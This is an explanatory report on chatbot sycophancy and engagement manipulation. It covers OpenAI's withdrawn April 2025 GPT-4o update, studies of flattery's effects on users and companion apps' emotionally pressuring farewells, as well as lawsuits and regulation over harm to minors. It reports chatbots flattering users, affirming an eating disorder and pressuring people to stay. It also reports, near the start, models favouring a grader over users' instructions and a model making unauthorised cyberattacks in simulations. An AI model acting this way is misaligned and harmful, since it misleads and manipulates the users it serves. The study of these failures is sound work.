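In the British tests, whole families of attacks became harder, which is evidence against the claim that developers only patch single outputs. But OpenAI achieved this mainly by improving the systems around the model. Retraining a filter changes what it detects but not the reward used to train the chatbot, much as TikTok's rule against repetitive videos doesn't change its ranking score. That may be enough for weapons and break-ins, because blocking a harmful answer prevents the harm. A filter is much less useful against flattery, because flattery contains no forbidden content to detect and a frank answer has to come from the model itself.

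Changing the reward can also go wrong. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises earlier joint work with OpenAI, which found that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progresses. Wang and Huang predict something similar. A rubric for frankness might at first produce honest advice, then answers that merely sound blunt because the grader rewards bluntness. The developer would need to check the answers against a measure it did not train on, and ideally also against what later happened to users.

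A repair also may not carry over to the next model. In simulations that UK AISI described in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out one kind of unauthorised cyberattack more often than the company's earlier models. Models may behave differently in simulations than in real use, and a more capable model can do more, including more harm. But the result is a reason to repeat old tests on each new model instead of assuming that earlier fixes still work.

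Comparing models is difficult because testers have no agreed standard for what to examine, how long to spend or what counts as a pass. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that AI companies also choose their own reviewers and have sought significant control over what those reviewers publish. The AI Evaluator Forum has issued a standard, AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document the conditions it worked under. That will help readers judge how independent a test was, but a developer can give testers independence and still ask them to examine only weapons, security and deception.

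Outsiders' findings may also change only a company's documents. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it expected the company to revise the report's published text. Correcting a flawed safety argument is useful, especially if managers rely on it, but it doesn't change the model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the new assessments "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions about development. It is too early to tell whether findings made under the agreements of late 2026 will influence those decisions.

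## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. No other reversal of a chatbot's objective has such a full public record. OpenAI published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, and some of them contradicted part of the company's account.

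### What the update changed

OpenAI keeps training its models after release, using a combination of reward signals. These measure whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes what the model learns to do.

The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is useful, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

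For example, if someone has a weak business plan, the primary signal might score a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might score the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Share of the reward that comes from thumbs | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 | Frank |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 | Frank |
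| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 | Flattering |

If two changes each moved 20% of the reward towards approval, either could pass a test alone, but together they would reverse the order. Something like this may have happened, since OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and each of these had looked beneficial. OpenAI did not publish the actual reward weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

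Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands every way it can go wrong. A thumbs-up is an explicit signal, the kind the European Commission wants TikTok to rely on more. The GPT-4o case shows that such signals can mislead too, especially when people rate an answer seconds after reading it and before acting on it.

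### What the tests found before release

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of the update and tested the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety on a small share of users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the update |
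|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness, on prepared questions | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Did not stop the release |
| User trial | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Positive |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |

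None of the tests that could inform OpenAI's launch decision measured sycophancy, although the company's published principles for its models discouraged it. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. The user trial was a poor substitute because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which the update had been trained to get. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both the training and the trial.

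The accounts differ on how clearly staff warned about flattery. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if nobody raised the Slack discussion in the formal review. Either way, managers knew that experienced staff had doubts.

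OpenAI released the update despite doubts about it, because the doubts were subjective and the trial users liked it. The company later called this "the wrong call". Amazon's designers lost a similar argument for making Prime's pages clearer, which was weighed against the number of sign-ups.

The trial also affected which model people got, in a way that a better training reward would not fix. Choosing the candidate that brings the most people back each day is itself a form of optimisation. If several candidates are equally accurate, a company that chooses by return visits may well pick the one that flatters users most.

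### From release to rollback

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete, and complaints begin right away |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI decides to withdraw the update and changes ChatGPT's instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | The rollback begins and takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI publishes its first account |
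| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its second account and new rules for launches |

Some of the flattery was merely silly, as when a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Other answers were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied.

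### The repairs, by kind

| Repair | Type of change |
|---|---|
| New instructions to the model | Constraint |
| Return to an earlier version | Objective, by undoing the latest training |
| Promised changes to feedback and training | Objective |
| A choice of personalities | Interface |
| Tests for sycophancy and a new launch rule | Review process |

OpenAI first changed the system prompt, a text that the model receives before each conversation, because this required no retraining. The change reduced much of the harm while engineers prepared the rollback.

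The rollback restored a March version known as GG, which was trained without the new reward but also flattered people. Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding. GG became the default again for hundreds of millions of people, some of whom had harmful conversations with ChatGPT that spring and summer.

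OpenAI promised to weigh "long-term user satisfaction" heavily in future training. Neither account explains how it would measure this. A survey asking people a month later whether they stood by a decision could reveal harm from flattery, but counting how many people still used ChatGPT after a month would probably have favoured HH.

The new launch rule addresses the April mistake most directly. OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (invented facts) as reasons to block a launch, based on staff's judgement, even when user trials look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launch, let some volunteers try updates early, and announce even subtle changes and their known limitations. The launch rule sets no threshold and gives nobody outside the company a say, so its value depends on whether managers will block a version that users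 like.

### Who forced the reversal

Users deserve most of the credit for the update's withdrawal. OpenAI staff had noticed the problem first but failed to stop the release. Users complained publicly as soon as the update reached them, and OpenAI decided to withdraw it within two days of completing the release. In its two accounts of the episode, the company does not mention a regulator, a court or an outside auditor. Press coverage may have added to its embarrassment, but the long investigations came after the withdrawal.

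OpenAI could reverse the update quickly because it still had the earlier model and needed no one's permission to restore it. It also had its own reason to act on the complaints, since a chatbot that people mock for flattery looks unreliable.

This kind of correction works less well for people who believe the flattery, because they have no reason to complain. A company that counts return visits may also mistake their attachment for satisfaction. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, but OpenAI still released HH the next month. The complaints in April came from people who recognized the flattery and were annoyed by it. OpenAI responded by restoring the previous version, which was milder but still flattered users.

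### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI reversed the removal within 24 hours, after requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Only paying subscribers got GPT-4o back, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

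That October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year-end. The pressure that had favoured HH in April remained six months after the company promised to resist it.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though developers could still use it in their own products. OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move creative work to a new model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. By then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day, but this understates its appeal because people on the free version could not choose it. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and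 0.1% of them would be about 800,000 people. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some people tried to build their own versions before the retirement.

Users who still prefer GPT-4o after months of using both models have reflected more than someone who presses a thumbs-up, so OpenAI cannot simply dismiss their preference as a mistake. But what they want on reflection may differ from what serves their interests, which makes divergence harder to define.

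But GPT-4o combined warmth, a writing style and a habit of agreeing, and users had to take all three, so people who asked for it were not necessarily asking for flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some users valued ChatGPT's validation as a form of therapy. Others felt that constant praise made its feedback meaningless, and some lost confidence in their work when they realised the praise had not been a real assessment. An adult can knowingly choose a warm chatbot, but it is much harder to knowingly choose false praise, because it pleases mainly those who believe it.

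*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment that suggests why people may prefer a flattering model. In it, 500 people talked to three unlabelled chatbots: one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. Of these people, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the affirming chatbot. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one more often cited its objective advice.

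### What flattery does to people's judgement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models still affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply.

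Telling participants that a reply came from an AI instead of a person made no significant difference, so labelling chatbots would probably not protect people. Participants also trusted the sycophantic replies more. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that they rated the quality of these replies 9% higher. The experiments measured people's intentions just after the conversation, not whether they later apologised.

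To look for slower effects, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to one of the three kinds of chatbot or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. The difference is small and comes from an exploratory measure, but a short trial before a launch would have missed it.

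*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the most reassuring evidence. In the study, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either on their own, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. If flattery drives people towards extremes, those who leaned in opposite directions should have ended up further apart.

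| | Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning | Change in the gap between the two sides, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | −0.22 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | −0.03, too small to distinguish from zero |

The ordinary chatbot favoured the user's side but still brought the two sides closer. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82.3% expected the gap to widen. Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned useful facts from the chatbot and allowed for its flattery.

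The two sets of results are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a franker one, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's main result compares an ordinary chatbot with none. When Conlon and Schwardmann compared their two chatbots, the more flattering one also did worse, wiping out the benefit. A flattering adviser can therefore be better than no adviser but worse than the same adviser without the flattery. Averages over short tasks are also weak evidence about the few people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day.

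### How much flattery users reward

Two experiments suggest that users' taste for flattery has a limit, so a company that trains on their approval would not necessarily drift back towards HH. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They also preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o without knowing which they were using, although three-minute chats about money are a poor test of companionship.

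Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. Nearly 400 people either debated policy with one of the resulting versions or got its feedback on their emails. In a separate test, a simulated user kept disputing the model's answers. The version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. Participants nonetheless found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, though they did not rate the two sycophantic versions above the ordinary one.

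User approval might therefore push a frank model to flatter as much as people are used to, and no more. That would fit the backlash of April 2025, but not the trial in which users preferred HH. It would also give a company little reason to reduce flattery below today's level.

### Whether newer models flatter less

GPT-5 seems safer than GPT-4o for people in distress. The advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two in October 2025 and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, but it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Without the same measurement for GPT-4o, nobody can tell whether GPT-5 reduced that number.

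Independent tests show no steady improvement across the industry. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their participants' opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including models current in September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and there was no significant trend after 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that average sycophancy in Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0, which suggests that a repair in one generation may not last into the next.

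Sycophancy results depend heavily on the test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found that recent models scored at or near zero for sycophancy on older tests, such as whether a model retracts a correct answer when the user objects. The models still accepted users' one-sided accounts of personal conflicts, though in a sample of only ten prompts. A low score can also mislead. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that OpenAI's o3 gave in to pressure more often than the less capable GPT-4.1 (18.0% versus 13.0%), but GPT-4.1 had agreed with so much at the outset that it had few opportunities left to give in.

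Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, built a test closer to ordinary use. An AI program played a user who pressed for agreement over five messages, and another AI program judged the replies. In 390 such conversations, eight recent models failed between 26.2% and 64.4% of the time. Nearly all the failures came after the first reply, so a test with a single question would have missed them. The figures are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers favoured scenarios that one model had already failed.

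They also checked, in 110 further conversations, whether a model ignored or dismissed what the user was feeling. They then repeated both tests with different instructions:

| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Put accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
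| Be accurate and warm | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

Telling the models to put accuracy first nearly eliminated flattery but made them much colder, which is what GPT-5's critics had complained of. Instructions that asked for both accuracy and warmth cut sycophancy by more than half in these two models without making them colder. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote those instructions to do well on their own test, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. The first result supports the pessimists' view that each repair brings a new harm, but the second shows that a developer that measures both failures can reduce one without worsening the other.

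## Lawsuits and regulation over chatbots' effects on minors and people in distress

Users' complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the April 2025 GPT-4o update, but people who depend on a chatbot, or who are too young or too unwell to judge it, are less likely to complain. Bereaved families, regulators and legislators have applied most of the pressure on their behalf, usually after someone was harmed.

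### The lawsuits against Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, most of them created by other users. Two former Google employees, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, founded the company in 2021. By March 2023 investors valued it at more than a billion dollars, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026). A briefing for California legislators reported that it had more than 20 million users, who spent an average of around two hours a day on it (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 243 (Padilla)*, 2025).

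In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. She alleged that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide because of his intimate conversations with the company's chatbots. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims and that the app was not a product under liability law.

Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead in May 2025. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of the court records. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned alleged defects, such as a lack of age checks, rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

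The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed in principle to settle, and Garcia dropped the case in October. Without a settlement, a jury might have had to decide whether designing a chatbot to hold a child's attention is a defect. Families in Texas, Colorado and New York also settled. The court records do not include the terms. Moen found that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

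### The end of open-ended chat for teenagers

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended conversations with its characters for under-18s by 25 November and introduce a new age-checking system, as Nolan (2025) reported for Fortune. In the meantime it limited these users to two hours of such conversations a day and gradually lowered the limit to zero.

No court or regulator had ordered this. Garcia's suit was a year old, the FTC had demanded information from the company in September, and 16 days earlier California had passed a law that regulates companion chatbots but allows minors to use them. A bill introduced in the US Senate the day before the announcement would have banned AI companions for minors. The company credited feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents, so outside pressure very probably mattered, but nobody can say which part was decisive.

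The ban restricts who may use the product, but the company did not announce any change to what its chatbots are trained to do. The ban removes the risk from open-ended chats on that app for teenagers whose age the company identifies correctly, but it does not protect a 19-year-old. No published study appears to have measured whether the teenagers who lost access felt better, felt worse or moved to another app.

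Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company kept operating while it looked for a buyer. Because Character.AI had adopted its ban voluntarily, a buyer could presumably lift it wherever the law allows.

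Users' private conversations were among the assets for sale in Character.AI's bankruptcy, and an auction was set for 1 December. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of user data, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Jones (2026) argued in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the court should first establish whether the company had any right to the data it trained its models on. If it had none, the FTC's orders to delete models built on wrongly obtained data would be a precedent for destroying the models instead of selling them.

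### The Raine case and OpenAI's changes

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI on 26 August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI's own software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing stopped the conversations. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he broke the terms of use.

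| Date | What OpenAI did | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | Introduced reminders to take a break | Raine suit not yet filed |
| 26 August 2025 | Acknowledged that safeguards can weaken in long conversations | Raine suit filed that day |
| 2 September 2025 | Promised parental controls within a month, and said sensitive conversations would go to models that reason before answering | Suit a week old |
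| 16 September 2025 | Announced software to predict users' ages | Matthew Raine testified to the Senate that day; FTC had demanded information five days before |
| 29 September 2025 | Launched parental controls | Suit and FTC inquiry under way |
| 3 October 2025 | Updated GPT-5's answers to people in distress | Suit and FTC inquiry under way |
| January 2026 | Began using age prediction in ChatGPT | California's law newly in force |
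| August 2026 | Launched ChatGPT for Teens | Florida had sued in June |

The lawsuit cannot have caused the break reminders or the less flattering GPT-5, released on 7 August, because both came before it. It probably did affect the parental controls, which OpenAI promised a week after the family sued and delivered on schedule. Age prediction is harder to attribute because the hearing, the FTC's inquiry and the lawsuit came so close together.

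Parental controls let a parent set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off some features and receive a warning if the system detects signs of acute distress. The controls work only if the parent and teenager link their accounts. Chapman and Steinberg found that few minors used similar tools on social media. Age prediction could reach more teenagers because it needs no action by a parent. It uses behaviour, such as the times of day when someone is active, to estimate whether an account belongs to a minor and, if so, applies stricter content rules.

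### OpenAI's figures before and after

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published results for that month's update. It tested GPT-5 on deliberately difficult conversations and counted how often the answers met its own standards. Clinicians it had recruited also compared the new model's answers with GPT-4o's.

| Subject | Met the standard, August GPT-5 | Met the standard, October GPT-5 | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, according to clinicians |
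|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% | 42% |

These are large improvements, and the clinicians' comparison suggests that they were not just an effect of OpenAI's scoring. But the figures cover only the chatbot's answers, and OpenAI published no measurement of whether people in distress were more likely to get help or recover after the update. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If only 1% of them received a bad answer, 12,000 people a week would be affected.

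The update went further than the parental controls because OpenAI trained the model to meet these standards. This changed what the model is rewarded for on these subjects, much as the rubrics for GPT-4 did. Under one standard, the model should not encourage people to prefer the chatbot to human relationships. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it did not judge ChatGPT's success by how much time people spent on it, but that October it still had a target for daily users. OpenAI set its own standard on attachment, and no outsider can stop it from relaxing that standard if growth slows.

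### Independent checks of the safeguards

There is much less evidence from outside the companies. A less redacted version of a court filing by Kentucky, made public in October 2026, alleges that in 2025 Character.AI's chatbots encouraged users to starve and injure themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce this behaviour after the company had added safeguards, and could not. That is mildly reassuring, but one journalist's informal attempt would easily miss a failure that is rare or appears only after weeks of conversation.

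Two consumer groups, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, tested a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist. It promised to keep whatever the user shared "just between you and me". The states quoted this promise to the bankruptcy court, which was considering whether to let the company sell such conversations.

The most relevant evidence on OpenAI comes from Pulipaka and colleagues, who found that GPT-6 Astra, a far newer model than GPT-5, still gave in to persistent simulated users in more than a quarter of conversations. Their test covered flattery in general rather than conversations about suicide, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's figures.

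### What happens when a user says goodbye

A company can make a chatbot safer in a crisis and still design it to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested for such design when a user tries to leave. Julian De Freitas, who led the study at Harvard Business School, is not the Character.AI founder with a similar name.

The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share rose above half among some of the longest conversations. An app can therefore often detect when a user is about to leave.

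They then ran 200 conversations on each of six companion apps. In each conversation, an AI program played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a character and said goodbye. Two people judged whether the character's reply to the goodbye applied emotional pressure.

| App | Farewells answered with emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
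| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average was 37.4% excluding Flourish, a wellness app run by a company legally committed to public benefit. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette in *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that this was much larger than the team had expected. Flourish's result shows that a companion app does not have to behave this way.

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random and could then leave or keep chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how much it would make them want to stop using the app.

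| Reply to the farewell | Further messages sent | Seconds stayed | Wish to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say before the user goes | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Asks if the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

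When users said they wanted to leave, every manipulative reply kept them longer than the neutral one, and the most effective raised the number of messages about 14-fold, by the paper's count. People stayed because they were curious or annoyed, not because they enjoyed the conversation, and many replied out of politeness. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, 75.4% of users repeated that they wanted to leave.

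Testing all six replies in an app and keeping whichever held people longest would select the one that promised one more thing. That reply would cause no significant rise in users who wanted to quit, so neither complaints nor lost customers would correct the app's behaviour. Optimising for time could therefore produce manipulation without anyone intending it. De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether this happened, since developers' instructions or the training data could have had the same result.

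The effects are small in absolute terms, about 80 extra seconds at most on average, and the participants were adults talking to an unfamiliar chatbot. A lonely teenager's response to a companion they had used for several months could be stronger or weaker. The audit also took place before Character.AI banned minors from open-ended chat. Repeating the audit would be cheap and would show whether two years of lawsuits have changed how these apps treat adults.

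### California's law and the clause it lost

The July 2025 version of California's Senate Bill 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) on 13 October without that clause.

| | July 2025 version | Law as enacted |
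|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and against encouraging more use | No rule |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | For everyone, at the start and every three hours | For known minors, and for anyone whom the chatbot could mislead |
| Reminder to take a break | None | Every three hours, for known minors |
| Audit | Regular independent audits, with a public summary | None |
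| Yearly report | How often users expressed suicidal thoughts, and how often the chatbot raised the subject | How often the company referred users to crisis services, and what its procedures are |

The law also requires companies to maintain and publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to take reasonable measures to keep sexual material from minors. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* interprets the removal of the audit requirement as a sign that legislators prefer disclosure and safety procedures to closer oversight. Trade groups had opposed the bill, but the published texts do not show who got the clause on engagement removed.

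The average Character.AI user spent about two hours a day on the app, so a break reminder every three hours would come too late for many users. The requirement also covers only users the company knows are minors, so a company that checks ages carelessly has to remind fewer of them. The law still allows a chatbot to send a 15-year-old messages pleading with them not to leave after ten minutes, as long as the messages avoid the subjects it covers.

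Nobody has a duty to check compliance. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, which may deter companies. The first yearly reports are not due until July 2027, and their main figure, the number of crisis referrals, will be hard to interpret. A rise could mean that the software got better at detecting distress or that more users were distressed.

Detecting suicidal thoughts also creates a privacy risk, because the company must analyse, and perhaps store, what people say at their worst moments. Character.AI's bankruptcy shows what can happen to stored conversations.

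California laws signed in September 2026 limit chatbot sessions as part of a package to protect children (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The package also penalises companies for harm to children (Education Week, 2026, *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media*). Maria Raine attended an event for the new laws with a photograph of her son, so her family's case may have influenced legislation before any court had ruled on the case. Session limits, like Meta's two-hour cap, restrict how long people can use a chatbot but don't change the chatbot's objective.

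### Other regulators and the attorneys general

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they test for harm before and after release, and how they enforce age limits. These questions are well suited to finding out what a chatbot maximises, but a company can answer them in full without changing its product.

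The agency confirmed in October 2026 that it had also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations. The investigation had produced no public findings by early December.

The attorneys general of 42 states and territories wrote to 13 companies in December 2025 about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked for safety tests before release, a way to recall harmful models, and independent audits that could be published without the company's approval. They also asked companies to keep revenue goals out of decisions about model safety, which comes closer to the objective than anything in SB 243. They wanted commitments by 16 January 2026, but the letter had no legal force of its own. There is no public record of anyone systematically checking what the 13 companies did.

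In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app had no real age check. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for breaches that included lacking a legal basis for its use of data and having an inadequate privacy notice. Luka had added age checks by then, but the authority examined them and found them still deficient.

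That follow-up makes Replika the best-verified of these cases, though the authority was enforcing privacy law, which barely addresses emotional pressure. More than two years after the first order, the Harvard audit found such pressure in 31% of Replika's farewells. Restrictions can also hurt people who are already attached to a chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which users reported something like grief when Replika removed erotic role play.

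Existing law might still cover such tactics. De Freitas and colleagues argue that they fit the FTC's description of dark patterns and the manipulative techniques covered by the EU's AI Act. But the AI Act bans a technique only if it causes or is likely to cause significant harm, and a regulator would struggle to show that a minute or so of extra conversation meets that standard. The EU's proposed KIDS Act directly addresses engagement signals, but in the context of recommending content to children.

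### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that ChatGPT was safe. The same approach had worked against Meta that summer.

The complaints also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to raise engagement and make them dependent. These suits challenge what a chatbot is built to maximise more directly than any other action described here. The GPT-4o episode gives them some support, since OpenAI chose the version that brought more people back each day. But OpenAI has since retired that model from ChatGPT, and to change the company's current products, the states will have to show that its later conduct was also unlawful.

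In a statement quoted by *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI says that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders. These protections address part of the complaint about children but not the allegation about engagement. To answer that allegation, OpenAI would have to disclose how much weight it gives return visits and users' approval when it trains a model and chooses which version to release.
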